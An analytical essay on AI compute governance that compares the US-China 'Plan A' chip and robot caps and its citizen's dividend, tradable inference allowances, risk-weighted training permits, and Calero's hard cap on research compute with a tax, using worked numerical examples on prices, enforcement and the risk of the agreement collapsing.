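Plan A puts the supply of new chips under joint control. Alexander considers this fairly easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Existing chips are somewhat harder to find, but most are in huge data centers, and investigators can trace others through customer records. He reports the group's estimate that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The two governments then move the chips to licensed data centers called whitesites, and each government sends auditors to check the other's monitoring equipment there.

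Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is also fairly optimistic, finding that countries could verify compliance with data center rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. Counting 80 million robots would be a separate task, and the countries would first have to agree on a definition of a robot.

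If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents when the count began, a government could be hiding the missing 1.5 percent, or 1.5 million of them. Alexander reports that the group calculated a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to set off runaway AI progress.

The monitoring would also affect ordinary users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, describes further worldwide caps on compute that depend on how much privacy a service guarantees. Consumer services that keep no record of what users ask could use only 100,000 H100-equivalents. Services with a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee could use 100 million, and those with no guarantee could use 100 billion. A member of the plan's team replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use left no record.

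### The Citizen's Dividend

Accounts of the plan differ on the size of the dividend. One puts it at $45,000 per person in 2032. Alexander says it starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

The permit price allows a rough check of the figure for 2032. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of some 340 million US residents. That is close, but it assumes the government sells every permit that year. If permits are permanent and the country already had 20 million robots, the government would sell only 60 million new permits and raise about $35,000 per person. Compute permits would add an unknown amount.

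Alexander's figures are harder to reconcile with the cap. He says the dividend follows compute production, which could grow at most 16-fold in two years. That would raise a $25,000 dividend to $400,000. The rest of the increase in his figures would have to come from another source, perhaps the adjustment for falling prices.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share the gains from AI, including state-issued compute and robot permits. In the paper's model, once AI can do every essential task, the supply of chips and robots limits growth, and their owners' share of income rises toward 100 percent. Taxing wages then achieves little. The policies most likely to reduce inequality give everyone a share of the capital, or tax capital and pay out a universal basic income.

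Auctioned permits and a dividend would together work much like a capital tax and a basic income. Leaving out taxes on wages, separate payments for AI services and foreign ownership, the model's equation for a country's disposable income is:

Income = (1 − τ) × rK + wH + T

Here rK is the income from capital, τ is the tax rate on it, wH is wages, and T is the total of equal payments to everyone. Suppose a robot earns its owner $100,000 a year and a one-year permit costs $60,000 (both figures are invented). The owner keeps $40,000, as if τ were 60 percent, and the other $60,000 goes into T. If the government gave robot owners the permits for free, the cap would limit the number of robots just as strictly, but the owners would keep the whole $100,000.

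### What takes the place of a price ceiling

Published summaries and reviews of Plan A mention no price ceiling, reserve or fee for exceeding the cap, so extra demand for chips or robots only raises permit prices.

Like a valve, the dividend could help protect the cap from repeal, because voters would receive more money when permits are expensive. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the group decided against recommending a near-total shutdown, which it calls Plan S, because it expected such an agreement to be unstable. The group thinks AI has to keep advancing and people need to receive something like a dividend. But the companies that pay for the permits would still have a strong reason to lobby against the cap.

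A price ceiling below $200,000 would break the fourfold limit on growth. Suppose the government sells one-year permits, there were 20 million robots the year before, and a ceiling of $100,000 raises demand from 80 million to 100 million. Growth would be fivefold, and revenue would fall from $16 trillion to $10 trillion. Voters would receive a smaller dividend while more robots competed for their jobs. If the lower price raised demand to 200 million robots, growth would be tenfold and revenue would rise to $20 trillion. A looser cap would then pay voters a larger dividend, so the dividend would no longer give them a reason to defend the cap.

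The effect on later years depends on how the agreement sets the next cap. If each country may have four times as many robots as it had the year before, a country with 100 million robots in 2032 could have 400 million in 2033, instead of the 320 million it could have had with 80 million. If the agreement fixes each year's total in advance, extra robots count toward the next year's total, so a country that paid to exceed its limit would only get its robots earlier. If the limit quadruples over a year at a steady rate, a country 10 percent above it is about 25 days ahead of schedule.

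### Selling the right to exceed a national cap

If the US government sold American companies permits to exceed the national cap and kept the money, it would be breaking the agreement. China would receive nothing and face a stronger rival. If two countries started with equal stocks of compute, and one grew its stock fivefold a year while the other kept to fourfold, the first would have almost twice as much after three years and nine times as much after ten. That is the same gap as in Alexander's example.

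American companies could instead buy permits from China. The world total would stay the same and China would be paid, but each sale would weaken China's position by reducing its own compute and adding to its rival's. If each country started with 5 billion H100-equivalents and China sold 500 million, the United States would end up with 22 percent more than China. Beijing would probably want to approve each sale, and the price would have to cover the loss of security as well as the commercial value of the chips.

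Such sales would also undermine China's reason for joining. Alexander argues that China might agree because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. A right to buy extra compute would let the United States pay to regain its lead. The critique questions his premise, since the American lead in AI models is perhaps only eight months and China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The plan's team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. Neither country would then have much reason to let the other buy an advantage.

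The Consortium could sell the extra permits itself and share the revenue. To preserve the balance, each time it sold permits in one country it would have to release a matching number to the other, much as both governments raise the capability ceiling together. China might accept this if its companies had enough chips to use their share. Otherwise, the matching permits would be worth little and only the United States would grow. A limited reserve that both governments had to agree to open seems more realistic than a price ceiling that companies in either country could trigger by buying.

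Even that would need a way to settle disagreements, and the critique's main objection is that Plan A has none. It cites an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique argues that treaties exist to replace this kind of contest with rules, and that governments will hesitate to sign one that doesn't. The plan's team replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be a significant improvement on the present, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one that worked. The objection is stronger for paid excess than for safety bans, because both countries may fear the same dangerous technique, but extra compute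 for one directly reduces the other's relative power.

### Dividing the caps

The two countries would also have to agree on their starting caps. If both caps then grew fourfold a year, the ratio between them would stay the same for as long as the agreement lasted.

Setting caps in proportion to existing stocks would favor the United States. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and China had 231,000. Other totals are much higher, so the ratio is more useful than the counts. By that ratio, a US cap of 5 billion would give China about 1.1 billion. China has roughly four times as many people, so equal caps per person would give it about 20 billion. Each government would reject the other's preferred rule, and the two figures for China differ by a factor of nearly 20, with no obvious compromise between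 them.

Equal national caps would come closest to the tie that Alexander describes. The United States could reach them by adding no chips until China caught up. Starting from the 2025 ratio, that would take about 13 months at fourfold growth. But American companies would lose more than a year of growth in a market where the plan forecasts extreme demand for compute.

Robots make the negotiation harder because the countries would be dividing an industry that barely exists. They could settle the chip agreement first and add robots a year or two later, which is apparently the expectation in the plan's supplementary material. In the United States, the robot cap could also become a partisan issue if one party wanted it tight to protect jobs and the other wanted it loose to create wealth.

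### Whether $200,000 is too little

The price of a robot permit looks low for such a fast-growing economy. Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year and earns $20 an hour after running costs, or $160,000 a year. Over ten years, at a 5 percent interest rate, those earnings are worth about $1.2 million today. If a permit lasted as long as the robot, companies should be willing to pay far more than $200,000 for it.

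But interest rates would probably not stay at 5 percent. In the story, US output grows by more than 80 percent a year, so investors could earn very high returns elsewhere and would pay much less for future income. At an interest rate of 80 percent, the same ten years of earnings are worth about $200,000, and the company would still have to pay for the robot out of that. Earnings per robot might also fall as the number of robots quadrupled each year. These figures are invented, but they show that the plan's price is not obviously wrong, and that it would be hard to choose a price ceiling in advance, since interest rates alone can change a permit's value sixfold.

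### Compute left over if the agreement fails

The researcher Tom Davidson worries that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", his term for a stock of chips that would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Without an agreement, a shortage of chips might prevent AI from improving itself very quickly. Years of growth under the agreement would end that shortage, so if it then collapsed, a race to superintelligence could be faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never signed. At the full rate of growth, each country would have 1,024 times its initial compute after five years under the cap.

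Alexander gives reasons to expect that the agreement will eventually collapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties held for decades, but Russia and the United States suspended cooperation in 2023 over Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He uses these cases to argue for finishing the safety research within a decade or two, but they also suggest that the two countries in the agreement should plan for what happens to the chips if it ends first.

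The plan relies partly on mutually assured compute destruction. Each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's data centers, so neither can expect to leave the agreement and use its chips in a race. According to the critique, this might not work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would depend on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from destroying both countries' chips.

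The agreement could also make a later race safer by giving researchers time to learn more about controlling advanced AI before the race begins. Davidson's argument is strongest if speed is the main source of danger, and weaker if the main problem is starting the race without that knowledge.

A large legal stock also makes hidden chips less important. A secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have 0.03 percent as much compute as the United States could legally hold in 2032. If the countries had dismantled most of their chips, the same project might give its owner a decisive advantage.

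A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a variant called Plan A*, which would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thought this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan would leave less compute available if the agreement failed, but it would also produce less growth and probably a smaller dividend.

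If the agreement collapsed, any excess built under paid rights would add to the stock that remained. A make-good rule could not remove that excess, because a country that has left the agreement has no later cap to lower.

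## Tradable inference allowances and risk-weighted training permits

Plan A would cap the chips in whole countries. Two proposals from early 2026 would instead have companies trade permits for particular uses of compute. One covers inference, which is running a finished model to answer users, and is meant to save energy and help smaller companies. The other covers the riskiest training runs and is meant to improve safety. Neither includes a price ceiling, a reserve or an exceedance fee.

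### Free allowances for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that AI companies have put scale ahead of efficiency, which raises electricity use and prices out academics and small companies. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 10^27 FLOP a year on inference to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day. They propose an annual limit on the power that large companies use to run models for consumers.

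They leave training out because they fear that a limit on all FLOP would harm research. They also think inference matters more, since it earns companies such as OpenAI much of their revenue and causes an outsized share of AI's emissions. A company could still train a model of any size, and running models for its own researchers would apparently not count toward the cap either.

Each year, a governing body would give free allowances to every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi chose free allocation because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. They take the formula from carbon markets:

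A_i = O_i × B × C_i

- A_i is the number of allowances that company i receives. Each one covers an amount of power, such as one megawatt.
- O_i is the company's output, which here means the FLOP it uses. As a model, Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU carbon market's two-year rolling average.
- B is the benchmark, the power that an efficient company needs per FLOP.
- C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy, or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

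The company's own power use per FLOP, E_i, then determines how many FLOP its allowances cover: F_i = A_i / E_i.

Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of compute, and both assistance factors are 1. Each company receives 100 allowances. The first needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of compute, so it has 20 allowances left to sell or save for a later year. The second needs 1.25 and must buy 25 allowances or cut its compute to 80 units. If it exceeds its allowances, it faces harsh penalties, though Bornstein and Bedi don't say how large.

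The benefit to small players depends on who receives allowances. A university lab that uses too few FLOP to be covered by the scheme would have no allowances to sell. The largest users would receive the most. Bornstein and Bedi defend this by arguing that equal shares would force a company like OpenAI to turn users away.

### Why a company uses fewer FLOP

Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how many FLOP, x, to spend on inference in a year. More FLOP improve performance, but by less and less, so they set the loss from imperfect performance at 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant. Each FLOP costs a for electricity, cooling and other infrastructure. Without the scheme, the company maximizes:

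u = −x^(−k) − ax

One more FLOP reduces the loss by kx^(−k−1) and costs a. The company stops when the two are equal, at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme, the company can also sell allowances for y FLOP at a price of b each. A negative y means that it buys. Its use and its sales together cannot exceed its allocation F:

u = −x^(−k) − ax + by, where x + y ≤ F

Because allowances have a positive price, the company sells every one that it doesn't use, so y = F − x. Substituting this gives −x^(−k) − (a + b)x + bF. The last term doesn't depend on x, so the company acts as if each FLOP cost a + b:

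x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is lower than before whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of free allowances changes the company's profit but not its use.

The paper's numerical experiments plot these formulas and use no data from companies. Bornstein and Bedi vary the running cost a from 10^−6 to 10^−1, first with a permit price of 10^−2 and then with a price equal to the square root of a. The scheme lowers use in every case, by an amount that depends on the permit price relative to the running cost. With k at 1, the fixed price cuts use by 99 percent at the lowest running cost and by 5 percent at the highest. The square-root price cuts it by 97 and 51 percent at the same two running costs. These prices are in the model's units of utility, so they do not show what a permit would cost in dollars.

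Two more plots show that the company can end up better off if it receives enough allowances. One varies the allocation from 1 to 100 units of 10^27 FLOP at a running cost of 10^−2. The other holds the allocation at ten units and varies the running cost. In the example with k at 1, the company cuts its use from ten units to 7.1 and sells its spare allowances, so it gains once its allocation passes about 8.3 units.

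Companies can sell those allowances only if others want to buy them. If every company were identical and received ten units, all would want to sell and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each would go back to using ten. If each received eight, the price would settle at about 0.0056, and all would be slightly worse off than without the scheme. The proof assumes a positive price, but the price will be positive only if the regulator issues fewer allowances than companies want.

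The model also leaves out the number of users and investment in efficiency. A company with twice as many users needs about twice the FLOP to give them the same answers, but in the model, more FLOP always mean better performance. The company also cannot invest in efficiency because E is fixed, so the proof shows that it would use less compute but not that it would become more efficient, which is the scheme's main purpose.

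### Allocation tied to output

The formula does not fix the total number of allowances, because when companies use more FLOP, their output rises and the regulator gives them more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But if the benchmark falls by 20 percent while companies use 50 percent more FLOP, the number of allowances rises by 20 percent. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade, where regulators never create new allowances, from credit programs, where the total can grow with the economy, and by that distinction their formula produces a credit program.

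California's carbon market uses a similar formula but also multiplies by a cap adjustment factor, according to *Allowance Allocation to Industrial Facilities*, a guide from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The California Code of Regulations defines this factor as accounting for the cap's decline. In 2013, CARB planned to hand out only 31 percent of all allowances using benchmarks, so a growing industry could receive more of them without raising the total. A compute regulator could fix the total more directly by cutting every company's allocation by the same percentage until the sum matched the cap.

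Even a fixed number of allowances would not cap the number of FLOP, because the allowances measure power. In the example with two companies, 200 allowances cover 160 units of compute if only the less efficient company uses them and 250 if only the more efficient one does. This is reasonable for a scheme meant to limit electricity use, but the scheme would be a poor way to limit AI development.

Tying free allowances to output also changes what companies do. The economics paper *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* concludes that such rules combine a tax on emissions with a subsidy to output. In the steel industry, the subsidy goes to making steel. Here output is measured in FLOP, so the scheme subsidizes the same computation that, according to the proof, it reduces.

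Bornstein and Bedi's model treats F as fixed. If each FLOP a company uses instead earns it r FLOP of free allowances, where r = C × B / E, the company's real cost per FLOP is a + b(1 − r). A company at the benchmark has an r of 1, so it pays only a and uses as much compute as it would without the scheme. The efficient company in the example has an r of 1.25. If k is 1 and a and b are 0.01, its cost per FLOP falls to 0.0075 and it uses 11.5 units instead of ten.

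A rolling average weakens this incentive by delaying the extra allowances, but doesn't remove it. Basing allocation on a fixed past year would remove the incentive. Bornstein and Bedi describe this method, known as grandfathering, but cite research finding that it does less to encourage investment in efficient technology. The regulator could also define output as something users value, such as answers served, but would then have to decide how many short answers equal a long one.

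### Permits weighted by risk

In February 2026, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, published a proposal for tradable training permits in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over a given period and require developers to hold permits for the compute they use.

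The number of permits a developer needs would depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their findings would help set a multiplier. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits for 100 units of compute, while one with 1.2 would need 120, so better safeguards would save a developer money. Christoph compares this to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Calero's hard cap would also reward safety, by granting extra compute to developers that present an adequate safety case.

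Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating, but he suggests no audit rate or fine. If audits catch one unreported unit in ten, the fine per unit must exceed ten times the permit price to deter cheating. In the earlier demand example, the price under a hard cap rises from 100 to 200 when demand grows, so a fine of 1,500 would be enough at first but then too low. A price ceiling would make enforcement easier because, with a ceiling of 60, any fine above 600 would be enough at either level of demand.

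### When a lower weight justifies more compute

Risk weights affect the total compute allowed as well as each developer's costs. The regulator fixes the amount of risk-weighted compute, so the actual compute that developers may use equals the number of permits divided by the average weight, which depends on the evaluations. With 1,000 permits, developers may use 1,000 units if the average weight is 1.0, 1,250 if better safeguards bring it down to 0.8, and 800 if it rises to 1.25.

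If risk is proportional to compute and the weights are right, risk-weighted permits cap total risk, which is what a safety regulator should want. At a weight of 0.8, each unit of compute carries 20 percent less risk than an ordinary unit, so 1,250 such units carry the same total risk as 1,000 ordinary ones. If safeguards cut risk by only 10 percent, the 1,250 units carry 12.5 percent more risk than the 1,000 ordinary ones, and if they cut it by 30 percent, 12.5 percent less.

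The standard is stricter if risk rises faster than compute. If risk rises with the square of total compute, for example, going from 1,000 to 1,250 units multiplies it by about 1.56, and safeguards would have to cut it by 36 percent, instead of 20, to offset the increase. A regulator that believed this would have to reduce the number of permits as the average weight fell.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives another reason to doubt that risk is proportional to compute. As in Gan's earlier paper, danger rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so 25 percent more compute makes progress about 12 percent faster. Safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the total. If a developer divides its extra compute in the same proportions as before, new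 capabilities therefore arrive sooner, when less safety knowledge has accumulated.

But Gan also finds that safety work can substantially reduce risk. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. This cuts the accumulated hazard by about half, so a weight near 0.5 might be fair for that developer. Even so, doubling the developer's compute might not be safe, because the extra compute would speed up capability research again. Gan calculated these figures from assumed risks, so they are not estimates of the real ones.

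### Errors in the weights

Risk-weighted permits depend on risk evaluations, which are hard to do well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of the state's governor, finds practical problems with thresholds based on such evaluations, in addition to the known weakness of compute as a measure of risk. Risk-weighted permits have both problems because they combine the two measures.

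Random errors in risk weights raise the total compute allowed, even if the errors average out. Suppose every developer deserves a weight of 0.8, but evaluators give half of them 0.6 and the other half 1.0. If each half holds 500 permits, the first may use 833 units of compute and the second 500. The total is 1,333 units instead of 1,250, so risk is about 7 percent higher than the regulator intended.

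Trading makes this worse. A permit covers 1.67 units for a developer with a weight of 0.6 but only one unit for a developer with a weight of 1.0, so developers whose risk the evaluators have underestimated can pay the most for a permit. If they bought all 1,000 permits, they could use 1,667 units, and total risk would be a third above the intended level. A minimum weight would limit the excess. With a minimum of 0.75, for example, 1,000 permits could cover at most 1,333 units.

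Developers would also have a strong reason to push for low weights. For a developer using 1,000 units, cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.9 frees 100 permits, worth $1 billion if permits cost $10 million each. Christoph notes that bank regulation has the same gaming problem. He also expects developers to split large runs to stay below the thresholds, which would take that compute out of the scheme.

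### Adding a fixed-price sale

Suppose a regulator fixed the total number of allowances in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme and added a price ceiling. In their model, if k is 1 and a is 0.01, a company uses five units at a permit price of 0.03 and about 5.8 at a ceiling of 0.02. The harm from the extra electricity grows gradually, so a price ceiling works well here. But an efficient company with spare allowances would receive a third less for each one. The ceiling would help companies that need to buy allowances at the expense of the small, efficient sellers that Bornstein and Bedi want to support.

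The right price also depends on which aim comes first. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal on the International Monetary Fund's blog to tax data centers' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An allowance for one megawatt, used all year, covers 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so a ceiling at that rate would be about $456,000 per allowance. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's prompts use 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which would take about 35 allowances. Those would cost $16 million a year, a small fraction of the $3.6 billion they estimate for the chips. A price based on environmental harm would therefore hardly restrain a large developer, and a price high enough to give small companies a useful income would need another justification.

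If allocation still followed output, using purchased allowances would also increase a company's later free allocation. A company at the benchmark that bought and used ten extra allowances would report ten more units of output and later receive ten more allowances free. The regulator would have to exclude output covered by purchased allowances from the calculation to stop one year's excess from becoming permanent.

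In Christoph's scheme, selling extra permits at a fixed price would weaken the limit most when developers were most dangerous. The table uses the earlier demand curve, 300 − 2Q, with 100 permits and a price ceiling of 60 per permit. It assumes that safeguards don't change what compute is worth to developers.

| Average weight | Units without a ceiling | Units with a ceiling | Extra permits sold |
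|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 125 | 126 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 83 | 114 | 37 |

At a weight of 0.8, the permits cover almost as much compute as developers would buy at the ceiling. At 1.2, the permits cover only 83 units, but developers buy 37 more permits at the ceiling price and use 114 units. Riskier developers still pay more per unit of compute, 72 instead of 48. But total risk-weighted compute, which the regulator meant to hold at 100, reaches 137.

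The ceiling would also reduce the reward for safety. If permits would otherwise cost $20 million and the regulator sells them for $10 million, the developer that lowers its weight from 1.0 to 0.9 on 1,000 units saves $1 billion instead of $2 billion. A regulator could restrict the sale to developers with low weights, but it would then rely on the same evaluations to decide who may exceed the cap.

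Some developers might also need extra permits because their models turn out to be riskier than expected. Evaluators cannot fully test a model before it exists, so they would have to set a provisional weight from the developer's plans and record. A developer might use 1,000 units at a provisional weight of 0.8, hand in 800 permits, and then learn that the finished model deserves a weight of 1.2. It would owe another 400 permits. If the regulator sold them at a fixed price, the developer could avoid a breach it could not have foreseen, but it would also know in advance what a bad evaluation would cost. Unless the regulator could also block the model's release, a developer willing to pay would have little reason to worry about the result.

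## A hard cap on research compute with a tax below it

Christoph's permits and Bornstein and Bedi's allowances would let a developer that wants more compute buy the right to it from another company. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) proposes a separate cap for each company that it could not pay to exceed. The company would pay a steep tax on the last portion of compute below its cap, whereas a safety valve usually charges for compute above the cap.

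Calero isn't sure that slowing AI down is desirable now or ever will be. He wrote the plan for a government that has already decided to slow it down, perhaps because of evidence of catastrophic risk or because AI has begun to speed up its own development. To address mass unemployment, he instead suggests a tax on deployed AI that rises with the model's capability.

### Three limits on one company

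The plan starts with a hard cap on the R&D compute a company may use in a year. Calero intends the cap for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a misaligned model or catastrophic misuse. Below the cap, he adds a tax for harms that grow gradually as AI improves and that society needs time to adapt to. The tax applies only above a threshold, so small companies pay nothing, and the rate rises with compute use.

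A separate limit applies to the FLOP in any single training run. Without it, a company could cancel its experiments and put its whole allowance into one model. If a final run normally takes ten of a company's 100 units, that model could use ten times as much compute as usual without breaching the yearly cap. The run limit also acts sooner, since Calero expects limits on R&D to bring benefits only in the medium to long term. It is also harder to evade, because a company would struggle to disguise a huge training run as serving customers.

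Calero would count all FLOP used in R&D, including failed runs, and any outside computing that a company pays for if the results help its research. A regulator could check the total by subtracting customer use from all the compute the company owns. If a company owns 300 units and says 200 serve customers, it has at most 100 of its own for R&D. If auditors can trace only 180 units to customers, the company has to explain the other 20. Some uses would still be hard to classify, such as compute for models that a company's own finance staff use.

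### Why research compute and not just training

According to Calero, most algorithmic progress comes from R&D compute, and final training runs use only about a tenth of it. A limit only on training runs would leave a company free to use the other nine tenths to find better algorithms. Such a limit would still slow research somewhat, because some methods work only at scale. Calero's example is reasoning, which would not have worked meaningfully in a model as small as GPT-2, however much compute researchers had used to look for it.

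The estimate of a tenth rests on very little evidence, as Calero acknowledges. Denain and Wu (2026) give figures for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while the two Chinese companies each spent less than $220 million over about a year.

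None of the three companies published its final-run share. For OpenAI, Epoch AI combined the company's reported total compute expenses with its own estimates of the released models' training costs. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D spending from stock market filings and estimated training costs from assumptions about chip prices and efficiency. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

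The figures also measure money, while Calero's cap would count FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If a dollar buys twice as many operations in a final run as in experiments, final runs that take a tenth of the spending would account for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

Even at MiniMax, more than three quarters of the spending went to something other than final runs, so the evidence supports a cap on all R&D. But there is too little evidence for a regulator to determine how large the run limit should be relative to the yearly cap.

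### One company's climb to the cap

Calero draws the tax as a curve and proposes no rates. The schedule below uses invented rates for a company with a cap of 100 units and replaces the curve with bands.

| R&D compute in the year | Tax on each unit in the band |
|---|---|
| First 50 units | None |
| 50 to 70 | $2 million |
| 70 to 85 | $8 million |
| 85 to 95 | $20 million |
| 95 to 100 | $50 million |
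| Above 100 | Not available at any price |

Suppose that in the first year, when the company uses Q units of compute, one more unit would earn it (40 − 0.5Q) million dollars after paying for chips and electricity. Suppose also that the 40 grows by 50% each year because better algorithms make each unit more productive.

| Year | Value of one more unit ($ million) | Units used under the cap alone | Units used under the cap and tax | Tax paid |
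|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 − 0.5Q | 80 | 70 | $40 million |
| 2 | 60 − 0.5Q | 100 | 85 | $160 million |
| 3 | 90 − 0.5Q | 100 | 95 | $360 million |
| 4 | 135 − 0.5Q | 100 | 100 | $610 million |

In the first year the company stops at 70 units, because one more would be worth $5 million but cost $8 million in tax. By the fourth year it pays the top tax rate and reaches the cap. One more unit would be worth $85 million to it, but the regulator sells none above the cap. If the regulator sold unlimited extra units at $50 million each, the company would use 170 units that year and 305 the next.

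After the fourth year, the company pays $610 million in tax every year, but only the cap limits how much compute it uses. Under a price ceiling, the cap would stop limiting its use, because the company could pay to exceed it.

Tax rates would have to be high to change a large developer's plans. Epoch AI estimates, based on reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. A tax bill of $610 million would have added about 15 percent to that.

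### What the tax adds

Calero matches each tool to a kind of harm, in line with Weitzman's argument, but he also has a practical reason for using both. If a government wants to prevent any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a cap does so directly, while the right tax rate would be hard to find. But a cap that is too tight could badly damage the industry, and a tax makes the economic cost easier to predict.

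In this plan, though, the tax makes only the smaller of a company's two costs predictable. The company in the example knows it will never owe more than $610 million a year in tax. But without the cap and tax it would use 270 units in the fourth year, and the 170 units it cannot have would be worth about $7.2 billion to it. Calero intends the hard cap to leave companies exposed to that larger cost.

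His other reason is what he calls an overhang. While a restriction is in force, chips and algorithms keep improving, so the gap grows between the models companies are allowed to build and those they could build. More companies and countries can then afford to cross the limit, and whoever crosses it gains more. When the government lifts the restriction, progress jumps. A tax relieves some of this pressure, because companies become willing to pay more and so use more compute.

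The tax in the example relieves pressure compared with a fixed cap of 70 units, because it lets the company climb to 100 instead of staying at 70 for all four years. But compared with the plan's cap of 100 alone, the tax makes the company use less compute in each of the first three years. Once the company reaches 100 units, only a higher cap can relieve the pressure. Calero therefore wants caps that can rise over time, at a rate the government can change.

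He is less sure how large the overhang would become. If a slowdown lasted five years, weaker demand for chips might also slow hardware improvements, which depend on producers making and selling a lot of hardware.

The tax restrains the company less over time, for the same reason that it releases pressure. In the first year, any rate above $5 million per unit would have kept the company at 70 units. The rate would have to exceed $25 million by the second year and $100 million by the fourth, so a fixed schedule would weaken every year, as a fixed price ceiling does. Calero suggests variable rates, and either automatic triggers or a planned path that tightens or loosens the limits unless someone overrides it.

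The company's payments would at least help the regulator decide when to act, because a company that pays $20 million for a unit has shown that the unit is worth at least that much to it. The regulator would not get this information from a hard cap without trading.

### Why Calero would not let companies trade

Calero thinks cap-and-trade suits carbon better than AI because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while a FLOP used for frontier AI research is not interchangeable with one used by a startup. Suppose ten companies hold ten permits each, and one buys the other 90. The total is unchanged, but that company now has ten times as much research compute as before and could produce a model that none of the ten could have built with only ten permits.

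Limits that companies cannot sell prevent this, and Kang's result in favour of a maximum for each user also supports such limits. But these limits don't fix the total. If ten companies have caps of 100 units each and five more enter the industry with the same cap, the total allowed rises from 1,000 units to 1,500. Calero accepts that company caps may not be enough, since published research and ideas that leak between companies would keep the whole field advancing. In that case he would add a cap on the whole field. He also expects company caps to restrain only the leaders, which would let others catch up and would make some risks worse.

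Calero's objection is strong against ordinary permits but weaker against Christoph's risk-weighted ones. His own tax separates companies by how much research compute they use, which is a rough guide to how dangerous their work is. It does not distinguish between a dangerous experiment and a harmless one at the same company.

### Room earned with a safety case

A company at Calero's cap can lawfully get more research compute only by submitting a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that it can manage the risks of faster progress. If the authorities approve the case, they raise that company's cap. Calero wants this to give companies a reason to invest in safety beyond what their customers demand.

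In the fourth year of the example, ten units above the cap would be worth $825 million to the company. Suppose it still had to pay $500 million in tax on them at the top rate. It would gain $325 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on the safety work needed for approval. If it could buy the ten units without approval for the same $500 million, the government would collect as much money, but the company would have no reason to do the safety work.

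A higher cap rewards only companies that have hit their current one. In the first three years the company chooses to stay below its cap, so raising the cap is worth nothing to it. A regulator that wanted to reward safety earlier could lower the tax rate for companies with an approved case.

A regulator selling extra compute only has to measure use and collect payment, but if the extra compute is granted for safety, someone has to decide whether a company's precautions are good enough. The company could then spend its $325 million on persuading that person instead of on better precautions. Calero recognizes this difficulty in regulation generally. Experts disagree about what the main danger is and what would count as enough protection, and he thinks a general slowdown might be better than a fight over that question. His safety cases reopen the dispute, but only for compute above the original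 cap. If the assessors prove incompetent, the regulator can stop granting increases and the original cap still applies.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would give assessors far more responsibility. Under the most ambitious of its four options, the government would limit risk directly, and several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company was running. In the group's example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation would aim to cut this to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies.

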